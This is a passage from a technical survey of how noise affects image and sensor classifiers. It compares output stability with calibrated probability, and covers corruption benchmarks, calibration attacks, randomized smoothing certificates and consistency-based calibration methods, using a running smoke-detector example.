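For a linear classifier with equal, independent noise in every input, distance from the boundary and probability rank all outputs in the same order. The rankings can differ when the boundary has corners. The earlier alarm, which sounds only if both temperature and smoke density are above their limits, is an example. If the temperature is 1 standard deviation above its limit and the smoke density is far above its own, the output frequency is 0.84. If both are 1.2 standard deviations above, the scene is farther from the boundary, but the output frequency is only 0.885² = 0.78, because noise in either input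 can keep the alarm from sounding.

How often noise changes the output also depends on its direction. Suppose two scenes each lie 0.2 from a flat boundary, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and 0.3 in the other. The output changes on 2% of readings if the boundary lies in the quieter direction and on 25% if it lies in the noisier one.

Using the probability density at the counterfactual instead of the distance would put these two scenes in the right order, but it would not help with corners. If one scene has one limit 1 standard deviation away and another has both limits at that distance, the density at the nearest counterfactual is the same for both scenes, but their output frequencies are 0.84 and 0.71.

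Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on three datasets. The first was a two-class version of the Iris flower measurements, which they classified with a random forest of ten small trees. The second was Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements with 32 continuous inputs, which they classified with a neural network with two hidden layers. For both, they drew normal noise at a range of scales, first equal and independent in each input, then with random correlations.

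On both datasets, ranking the test points by distance from the boundary gave a partly different order from ranking them by real-world robustness, the probability that noise leaves the classifier's output unchanged. How well the two rankings agreed depended on the noise scale, and the scale with the best agreement depended on the classifier. An engineer can't choose the noise scale, because the real errors in the application determine it. Many points also had a robustness close to 1 despite widely different distances, because once a point is far enough from the boundary, moving it farther away has almost no effect on how often noise changes its output.

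Random correlations changed the results noticeably for Iris but very little for Ionosphere. The number of inputs is a likely reason, because random correlations make the noise in any given direction vary by roughly a third for the four Iris measurements but by only about an eighth for 32 inputs.

The third test used the fog predictor for Graz airport. Its weather data come from the nearest point of a 25-kilometre grid, and it predicts whether visibility at the airport is below 10 km, a much looser limit than the 1 km that usually defines fog. Scher and Trügler divided hourly data for 2022 into four-week blocks, with two weeks for training, one for validation and one for testing. This kept neighbouring hours, which have similar weather, mostly in the same set.

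Here the size and correlations of the errors differ from hour to hour. Two hours with identical best guesses are the same distance from the boundary, but the output is less stable in the hour with the more uncertain weather data. For many hours the real-world robustness was almost 1, so the uncertainty in the weather data hardly mattered. Some hours had lower values, and a meteorologist might want to check those forecasts, which could not have been identified reliably from the distance alone.

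Part of the disagreement in these experiments may come from the search for counterfactuals. Scher and Trügler acknowledge that such methods only approximate the nearest counterfactual, and the software they used for Iris had trouble converging on Ionosphere. The experiments don't separate this error from the effects of corners and uneven noise. Sampling error was negligible, since 20 repetitions with 10,000 draws per point correlated above 0.999.

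### Corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich released the best-known tests of natural perturbations, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, in 2019. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to photographs, including noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital effects such as compression, each at five levels of severity. The score for each type is the classifier's error rate relative to that of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and the overall score is the unweighted average over the 15 types.

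The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much depends on the assumed mix. ResNet-50 scored 77 overall, where 100 is AlexNet's error, but 57 for changes in brightness and 89 for blur from frosted glass. Other weights could have put the average anywhere between those two. A different mix can also reverse a comparison. A version of VGG-19 beat ResNet-18 overall, with 82 against 85, but ResNet-18 won on pixelated images, with 80 against 85. An engineer whose camera produces pixelated images would choose the wrong network based on the overall score.

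ImageNet-P is closer to the output-frequency test because it needs no labels. It contains sequences of more than 30 slightly different versions of each image, and its flip probability is the share of steps at which the output changes. For most perturbations, such as a slow rotation, the metric compares each frame with the previous one, but for noise it compares each frame with the clean image. The two comparisons give different flip probabilities. If the clean image gives a positive output and noisy copies do so 84% of the time, a noisy copy's output differs from the clean image's 16% of the time, but the outputs of two noisy copies differ 27% of the time.

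Both benchmarks include categories called Gaussian and shot noise, but the noise is added to finished photographs. Sensor noise in a camera enters the raw values before processing, so neither benchmark measures it as a camera would produce it. More recent datasets use real recaptures. For the 2024 dataset described earlier, researchers photographed 2,000 displayed images under different lighting. Recaptures avoid simulating a corruption, but the researchers still decide which conditions to include and how often.

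In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) objected that ImageNet-C's severity levels aren't comparable between corruptions. They adjusted the strength of six natural perturbations and one adversarial perturbation until each reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The natural perturbations were elastic distortion, waves, a large dot that hides part of the image, blur, loss of colour and normally distributed noise. They then trained networks on each kind of altered image, using five datasets.

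Perturbations with the same average effect produced very different results when used for training. Networks trained on adversarial images did better against attacks but worse on naturally perturbed images. Training on images with elastic distortion, waves or hidden areas improved performance against both attacks and natural perturbations. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images for all five datasets except CIFAR-10.

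Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training also made a network more tolerant of noise, and they recommended testing the two kinds of robustness together. Their finding seems to conflict with these results, but their network used CIFAR-10 and they tested it with additive noise, for which the geometry predicts a close connection. A wave or a rotation moves pixels instead of adding a small random amount to each. Even a uniform brightness increase of 0.05 has a length of 2.8 in a CIFAR-10 image, far more than the 0.23 in the earlier example. A network that resists short changes in every direction may therefore still fail under long changes in a few particular directions.

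### Attacks on the stated probability

An attacker can cause harm by changing only a classifier's stated probability. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) shows that small changes to an image can make a classifier much more or less confident without changing its predicted label. Accuracy then stays the same, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. The harm occurs in later decisions that use the stated probability, such as whether to send a case to a human because its probability is below 0.7.

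In the running example, lowering a reading from 0.1 to 0.02 reduces the slope-17 detector's stated probability from 0.85 to 0.58, but the output is still positive. An output-frequency test on unaltered scenes can't reveal this weakness because it doesn't include deliberately chosen changes.

Averages over noise can nevertheless limit what an attacker can do. With randomized smoothing, described earlier, a system's output can be the majority decision over many noisy copies of an image. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the output frequency over these copies is q, a change of length ε cannot reduce it below

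Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ)

A linear detector reaches this limit exactly. With q = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, a change of length 0.1 leaves the frequency at 0.91 or higher. The frequency stays above one half for every change shorter than 0.23, so the majority decision stays the same. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives guarantees of this kind for the majority decision, not for a single run of the detector. In practice, the guaranteed distance is somewhat shorter because q has sampling error.

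The same formula limits the mean score. If the mean score is 0.8, a change of length 0.05 can only move it to between 0.63 and 0.91. Kumar and colleagues obtain tighter limits by applying the formula to the share of copies that score above each of many thresholds and adding up the results. For the detector that returns 0.55 for every noisy copy, the simple formula allows the mean score to fall to 0.35 after a change of this size. But all of its copies score above every threshold below 0.55, and under the formula a share of 1 stays at 1, so the tighter lower limit is 0.55.

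Obadinma and colleagues calculated this kind of lower limit for attacked and unaltered images and found little difference, although the attacks made the majority decision less accurate. They consider such methods too slow and inaccurate to replace other defences.

A limit on each score also limits label calibration. Obadinma and colleagues credit Emde and colleagues (2023) with extending certification to the worst-case calibration error, which is the largest error that any combination of scores within their limits could produce.

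This worst case can be much larger than the change in any single score. Suppose 100 cases all have a mean score of 0.8 and 80 of them are truly positive, so the label calibration is perfect. An attacker who can make changes of length 0.05 might lower the scores of the 80 positive cases to 0.63 and raise those of the 20 negative cases to 0.91. The calibration error is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.63) + 0.2 × 0.91 ≈ 0.48

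No score has moved by more than 0.17, and every output is still positive at a threshold of 0.5. If the attacker could only lower all the scores together, the error would be 0.17. To cause the larger error, the attacker must know which cases are truly positive, and a certificate has to allow for an attacker who knows this. The maximum is harder to calculate for real data because changing a score can also move the case into a different bin.

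## Whether a stable output is a correct one

A detector can give the same output on 99% of the readings of a scene and still be wrong. Several researchers nevertheless propose reporting how often a classifier repeats its output as the probability that the output is correct. This is attractive because counting outputs requires no labels. The repeat frequency equals the probability of being correct in one special case, which shows what must be true for the substitution to work.

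### When the two probabilities are equal

Suppose a detector receives a reading x₀ and four conditions hold:

1. The scene value fixes the true class, which is positive if the value is above 0 and negative otherwise.
2. The detector's boundary b is also at 0.
3. The noise is normal, with the same standard deviation σ for every scene.
4. All scene values were equally likely before the reading (a flat prior).

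As shown earlier, the last two conditions mean that the possible scenes are normally distributed around x₀ with standard deviation σ. The true class is positive if the scene value is above 0, so

P(Y = 1 | x₀) = Φ(x₀/σ)

A tester who has only the reading can add simulated noise to it and count the positive outputs. These copies are also normally distributed around x₀ with standard deviation σ, and the detector is positive for every copy above b:

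P(positive output) = Φ((x₀ − b)/σ)

When b is 0, the two formulas are the same. For example, both give 0.841 for a reading of 0.1 and a noise of 0.1. The calculation uses no labels, but knowing that the boundary belongs at 0 requires labels or other knowledge of the true classes.

The equality holds only when noise is added to a reading. If the tester knows that the scene value is 0.1, the true class is certainly positive, but the output frequency is still 0.841.

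### When a condition fails

If scene values are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a reading of 0.1 probably came from a scene with a value closer to 0. By Bayes' rule, the scene's value has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.071 given that reading, so the probability that the true class is positive is Φ(0.05/0.071) = 0.760. The noisy copies are still positive 84.1% of the time, because they don't depend on which scenes are common. The earlier probability of a positive repeat was also 0.760, but only because the scene values and the noise happen to have the same standard deviation here. If the scene values cluster around −0.1 instead, as they might for a camera that rarely records smoke, the probability that the true class is positive falls to 0.5.

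A misplaced boundary has the opposite effect. With b at −0.1 and a flat prior, the reading lies two standard deviations above the boundary, and 97.7% of copies are positive. The output is more stable because the boundary is farther from the reading, but the evidence about the scene is the same, so the true class is still positive with probability 0.841. At a reading of −0.05, this detector is positive on 69% of copies, and a positive output is wrong 69% of the time.

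A scene's value may also not determine its class. Suppose a fifth of the scenes with values above 0 contain steam that looks exactly like smoke, the rest contain smoke, and no scene below 0 contains smoke. At a reading of 0.1, the probability that the value is above 0 is 0.841, so the probability of smoke is 0.8 × 0.841 = 0.67. With a much better sensor, the output frequency would rise almost to 1, but the probability of smoke could not exceed 0.8.

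Photon counts are an example where the noise isn't normal. Suppose a pixel's true class is positive if it receives more than 2 photons on average, and the detector outputs positive if it counts more than 2. For a count of 4 and a flat prior, the true class is positive with probability 0.947, but the detector outputs positive for only 76% of copies drawn with an average of 4. This is partly because dim pixels have less shot noise, so they rarely produce a count as high as 4.

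### Consistency Calibration

Tao and colleagues, who proposed the consistency view described earlier, also developed a method from it called Consistency Calibration. It replaces the stated probability with the share of altered copies that the classifier assigns to each class.

They first tested the idea on artificial data. They drew points from two overlapping normal distributions, one for each class, and trained a network on a million points from each. For each of 100,000 test points, they calculated the true class probabilities from the two densities. They then estimated these probabilities from the network's outputs on 100 noisy copies of the point, with an average error of 0.3% at the best noise strength. The usual method, which counts correct predictions among points with similar confidence, had an error of 0.57% at its best setting. With 100 copies, sampling error alone can reach 5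 percentage points where the classes overlap, so most of the test points must have been in areas where one class was almost certain.

If both classes have the same spread, the true probability is a sigmoid of the distance from the boundary, and the share of positive copies is Φ(distance / noise strength). As noted earlier, these curves nearly coincide if their scales match, which explains the good result. In the population where scenes are equally often 0.1 and −0.1, for instance, the true probability at a reading x is sigmoid(20x), and copies with a noise of 1.7/20 = 0.085 reproduce it almost exactly. But the sensor's noise is 0.1, so the noise level that best predicts the label differs from the level the detector encounters in use.

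On photographs, Tao and colleagues compared the method with temperature scaling. The figures are expected calibration errors (ECE) with 15 bins:

| Network and images | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Consistency Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.34% | 1.38% | 0.78% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.52% | 5.71% | 1.25% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.76% | 2.09% | 1.53% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 6.40% | 3.76% | 1.72% |

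These are large improvements, though a method that corrects groups of similar images separately did better on the last network, with 1.39%. Consistency Calibration also had a worse cross-entropy than the other methods, which Tao and colleagues attribute to lower confidence in correct predictions. Another likely cause is that a class predicted for none of the copies gets a probability of zero, and cross-entropy is infinite when the true class has probability zero.

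### Whether the method needs labels

Tao and colleagues used labels to choose the strength and type of the noise, by minimising the ECE on a validation set. This set had 5,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and a fifth of the original validation images for ImageNet. They write that their method requires no label information, which is true of counting outputs but not of this tuning. They list the tuning among the method's limitations.

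The choice of noise strongly affects calibration, and the better choice differs by dataset. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error was 1.25% with uniform noise and 2.49% with normal noise. On ImageNet, it was 2.29% with uniform noise and 1.27% with normal noise. The noise is therefore a setting fitted to the labels, like the temperature in temperature scaling, and not a measurement of any disturbance.

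Fitting the noise can correct for a prior that isn't flat. When scene values cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, making the copies with a noise of 0.141 instead of 0.1 gives the correct probability at every reading, including 0.760 at 0.1. A tester would need labels or the distribution of scenes to find the 0.141. Fitting the noise can't correct for a misplaced boundary, though. With the boundary at −0.1 and a flat prior, a noise of 0.2 gives the correct 0.841 at a reading of 0.1, but at −0.05 it gives 0.60 when the true probability is 0.31.

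The results in the table also come from noise added to the logits, not to the images. The network runs once, and the program adds 1,000 draws of noise to its logits and counts how often each class comes out highest. This is fast, but it doesn't test how the network responds to a different input. In the running example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the logit gives a frequency of 0.69 for the slope-5 detector, 0.96 for slope 17 and over 0.99 for slope 50, while sensor noise gives 0.841 for all three.

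With two classes, adding noise to the logits and counting how often the same class wins is almost the same as temperature scaling. If each logit gets independent normal noise with standard deviation v and the winning logit leads by m, it stays the largest with probability Φ(m/(v√2)). A sigmoid of m with temperature v√2/1.7 matches this probability to within 0.01. Consistency Calibration's advantage over temperature scaling must therefore come from having many classes, using uniform noise, or the tuning. It was tuned on the ECE, whereas people usually fit a temperature to the cross-entropy.

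For users without a labelled set, Tao and colleagues recommend altering the image with the random crops and mirroring used in training. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the calibration error of a ResNet-50 without any tuning. Adding random colour changes reduced it further, but when the changes were too strong, accuracy fell and the calibration error rose sharply. Without labels, a user still can't tell whether crops of that size give correct probabilities on new data.

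### Classifiers that return only a class

Some commercial services return the most likely class and no score, so any confidence has to come from repeated queries. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, send the service altered versions of an image and calculate the share p_A that keeps the original class. They convert the share into a confidence:

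confidence = sigmoid(a · Φ⁻¹(p_A))

The formula reverses the calculation for a linear detector. Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the distance to the boundary in units of noise, and multiplying it by a converts it into a logit. If a detector keeps its output on 84.1% of copies, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1. The confidence is then 0.62 with a = 0.5, 0.85 with a = 1.7, and 0.99 with a = 5, which are the stated probabilities of the detectors with slopes 5, 17, and 50. It is impossible to tell from the outputs alone which value of a is right, so Pitas and Arbel choose it using a labelled validation set.

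Trusting every prediction completely gave ResNet20 an ECE of 31.6% on CIFAR-100, which equals the network's error rate. Using ten copies of each image with normally distributed noise reduced the ECE to 20.5%, and using ten random rotations reduced it to 4.7%. On ImageNet, with only two queries per image, the gains were small. For one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the ECE fell from 14.7% to 12.8% with rotations and to 14.3% with noise.

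Complete trust is a weak baseline, however. Anyone with the validation set could bring the ECE close to zero by giving every prediction the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy. The Brier score, a squared error summed over the classes, is a fairer comparison because it also depends on how well the confidences distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. For ResNet20, rotations scored 0.533, while a constant confidence of 68.4% for the original predictions would have scored 0.531 (lower is better). Rotations did distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, but accuracy also fell from 68.4% to 65.9%, which probably cancelled the benefit.

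Pitas and Arbel attribute the poor results under normal noise to how the noise affects the network's last layer before the output. Noise of the same strength moved this layer by different amounts for different images, so equal shares didn't mean equal distances from the boundary. The movements also didn't follow the normal distribution that Φ⁻¹ assumes. The first problem was smaller with rotations. Both problems tended to be worse where the ECE was higher, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.42.

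### Systems that vote over noisy copies

A system that uses randomized smoothing routinely measures how often its classifier gives an output, because it returns the class the classifier predicts for most noisy copies of the input. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure. The system selects the most frequent class from one set of noisy copies, then uses a second, independent set to compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on how often the classifier predicts that class. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that the system declines to answer if the statistical evidence is too weak.

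In the running example, a reading of 0.1 gives 841 positives in 1,000 draws. This puts a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 0.82 on the probability that a single run of the detector on a noisy copy comes out positive. The vote itself would come out positive practically every time.

Randomized smoothing guarantees that small changes to an input won't change the output, but not that the output is correct. If 99% of the noisy copies of a cat photograph are classified as "dog", the system certifies "dog". *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* therefore counts an image in its certified accuracy only if the output is both guaranteed and correct. On ImageNet, with a noise of 0.25, 67% of outputs were correct, and 49% were both correct and guaranteed against changes of length 0.5. Raising the noise to 1.0 allowed guarantees against changes up to length 3, but only 44% of outputs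 were correct, and 12% were both correct and guaranteed at that length. The operator chooses this noise to resist attacks, so the frequency of an output under it doesn't measure its frequency under sensor noise unless the two kinds of noise happen to match.

### Evidence that stability adds little

An output's stability would be useful evidence of correctness if it revealed errors that the stated probability does not. Kalita and Singh tested this in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026). They altered each image in six mild ways: a rotation of 2°, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of altered copies that keep the original class, and 1 minus the mean change in confidence. They ran 201 evaluations on three sets of photographs and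 one set of retinal scans.

The table shows how well each score separates correct from incorrect predictions on unaltered images. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Networks | Softmax confidence | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, last layer retrained | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers, last layer retrained | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
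| Thirteen networks of mixed design | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 0.854 | 0.786 |

The consistency score was worse in every group, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. In the first group the difference was 0.057, with a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.073. The share of copies that kept their class was even worse on its own, at 0.700, partly because most images kept their class on all six copies and so had the same score. An output frequency from thousands of draws could rank those images more finely.

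A second result doesn't depend on the number of copies. Let γ be the winning logit's lead over the runner-up, and let Δ be the list of changes that an alteration makes to the logits. The class can change only if some rival makes up the whole lead. The most a rival can gain on the winner is |Δ_winner| + |Δ_rival|, and the sum of two components is at most √2 times the length of the list. Every change of class therefore satisfies

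γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

If the top logit leads the next by 3 and the alteration changes the logits by a vector of length 2, the class can't change, because the lead can shrink by at most √2 · 2 ≈ 2.83.

The unaltered output already contains the lead γ, so altered copies add information about correctness only if wrong predictions move more, or less, than correct ones with the same logits. Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each run into ten groups by lead and checked whether the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions within a group. The result was 0.515, hardly better than guessing. On ordinary images, a prediction is unstable mainly because its lead is small.

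Copies are still useful because averaging the confidence over them improves the estimate itself. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, averaging over mirrored and shifted copies gave 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single run. Counting disagreements, by contrast, mostly repeats information already in the lead.

Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to identify stable outputs in a single run. For each image in an unlabelled set, they measure the largest √2 · ‖Δ‖ across the six alterations, then find the value that only 5% of images exceed. They certify a new image if its lead is above this value. If the new images resemble the old ones, at most 5% of all images will be both certified and unstable. In practice, 23% of images were certified, and 0.02% of all images were both certified and unstable. An engineer could use the same rule, with simulated sensor noise in place of the six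 alterations, to decide which scenes don't need sampling.

### Noisy images and attacks

Stability was more informative when the image was already corrupted. On CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of added noise, the networks' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points on average. On these images, the consistency score was 0.05 to 0.11 better than the lead at separating right from wrong predictions. With blurring alone, it reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the lead. A blur removes some of the noise, so if it changes the output, the noise probably produced the original output.

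On noisy images, combining consistency with confidence improved the separation by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination to labelled examples with the same kind of noise. The gain fell to 0.067 when the examples had other kinds of noise, and to 0.009 when they were clean. For blurred images, a combination fitted to other types of corruption did worse than confidence alone. A user therefore has to know roughly how the images are corrupted before these scores help.

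Results were similar for attacked images. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 made the networks very confident in the wrong class, so softmax confidence distinguished clean images from attacked ones with a score of only 0.37, compared with 0.83 for the consistency score. When the attacker also tried to keep the output stable under the six alterations, at a limit of 4/255, detection fell to 0.09. But only 6% of these attacks changed the output, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. Kalita and Singh tried only one attack of this kind and do not claim that the consistency score would withstand better ones.

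### Stable but wrong

The retinal scans are the clearest case of outputs being much more stable than accurate. A ResNet-18 with a retrained last layer classified 62.9% of the scans correctly, but it gave 91.3% of the altered copies the same class as the originals. The 91.3% is slightly too high because the scans are only 28 × 28 pixels and a 2° rotation left them unchanged. Without the rotation, it would be about 90%. Slight noise changed the class of 22% of scans across the convolutional networks, which is more than the average suggests.

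The mix of classes partly explains this. In the training data, 47% of the scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen (deposits under the retina). In the test data, all four classes were equally common. The network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong outputs for them were as stable as its other outputs.

In the running example, suppose scenes are at 0.1 or −0.1, and only 2% of the training scenes are positive. A detector that learns the correct probabilities for this mix has its boundary at ln(49)/20, or 0.195. For a scene at 0.1, it gives a negative output on 83% of readings. That boundary is sensible for the training mix, but in a population where the classes are equally common, the detector consistently misses most positives.

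The remedy is to add the logarithm of the ratio of new to old class shares to each logit. On the retinal scans, this raised the share of drusen recognised from 14% to 53%, averaged over all the models, and reduced the gap between mean consistency and accuracy from 26 to 16 percentage points. Retraining the whole network also reduced the gap but did not close it, and Kalita and Singh do not explain the rest.

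### Calibration and the ranking of errors

The results of Tao and colleagues and those of Kalita and Singh seem to conflict because they measure different things. The ECE depends on the values of the stated probabilities, while the separation score depends only on their order. For example, the detectors with slopes of 5, 17 and 50 all have the same separation score. Consistency Calibration can therefore make the stated probabilities much more accurate without improving their order.

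A classifier's calibration can also improve while its confidence becomes worse at separating correct outputs from wrong ones. Pitas and Arbel tried to improve their formula by learning the shape of the curve from CIFAR-10 and applying it to CIFAR-100. For one network, MobileNet, the ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.0%, but the separation score fell from 0.706 to 0.538. The network was now giving nearly every image a confidence close to the network's average accuracy. Its Brier score of 0.421 confirms this, since a constant confidence would have given 0.425.

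Tao and colleagues found that, among predictions with more than 99% confidence, the winning logit's lead was much smaller when the prediction was wrong. The softmax hides this difference because it pushes the probabilities of both right and wrong predictions close to 1. Kalita and Singh also found that, among predictions with at least 90% confidence, the lead separated right from wrong with a score of 0.773, while the share of unchanged copies scored only 0.508. The useful information was in the logits of the original image, and adding noise to those logits is one way to turn that information into a better probability.

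### Choosing a correction

If the user needs the probability that an alarm is real, the stated probability should be fitted to labelled cases with the same mix of scenes and the same noise as in use. Temperature scaling is the simplest method. *Neural Clamping* (Tang, Chen and Ho, 2022) also adds one fixed, learned pattern to every input and fits it together with the temperature. For one network on CIFAR-100, its ECE was 36% lower than that of the best existing method tested. The method doesn't measure stability, because it adds the same pattern every time.

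A temperature fitted at one noise level can be wrong at another. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) reports this problem in methods that explain a prediction by hiding parts of the input. Temperature scaling fitted to whole images increased a vision transformer's largest calibration error on partly hidden images from 0.262 to 0.306. Their method, ReCalX, fits a separate temperature for each range of how much of the input is hidden, which reduced the error to 0.008. These errors are based on cross-entropy, so they aren't comparable with an ECE. For each range, they used 200 labelled images with ten altered versions of each.

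The same approach would suit a camera, which knows its own gain and exposure time and so roughly how noisy each image is. In the population with equally common scenes at 0.1 and −0.1, the slope that matches the labels is 0.2/σ², while the slope that matches the output frequency of a known scene is 1.7/σ. A detector with a slope of 20 would need these temperatures:

| Noise | Temperature to match labels | Temperature to match output frequency |
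|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

At a noise of 0.1, a single temperature would come close to calibrating the detector to both the labels and its own output. At 0.2, a detector calibrated to the labels states a probability lower than the rate at which it gives that output.

Some users need a limit on the label error instead of a correction. For medical images, *CalCErt* (2026) bounds the calibration error in each bin under small changes to the input. The bound is the sum of the error measured on unaltered images, an allowance for the finite sample, and the most that the changes could move the mean confidence. The last term assumes that confidence changes almost linearly with the input, so the bound can fail when that approximation is poor.

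If the user needs to know whether a second reading would give the same output, the engineer should fit the stated probability to output frequencies. The engineer simulates readings at a stated noise level, runs the detector on them, and chooses the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy, using the detector's outputs rather than the true classes as labels. One simulated reading per scene is enough if there are many scenes, because the errors average out. For the slope-50 detector at a noise of 0.1, this gives a temperature of about 2.9. One temperature can't correct for gradients that differ between images, so a network may need a separate estimate for each scene.

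An alarm system often needs both numbers because the right action depends on both. If the probability of fire is 0.84 and about 84% of noisy copies are positive, as when all four conditions hold, more readings will help. Four readings that average 0.1 raise the probability to 0.977. But if the output hardly ever changes and the probability of fire is 0.8 because steam looks the same as smoke, a hundred more readings from the same camera will leave the probability at 0.8. The operator then needs a heat sensor or someone to check in person.
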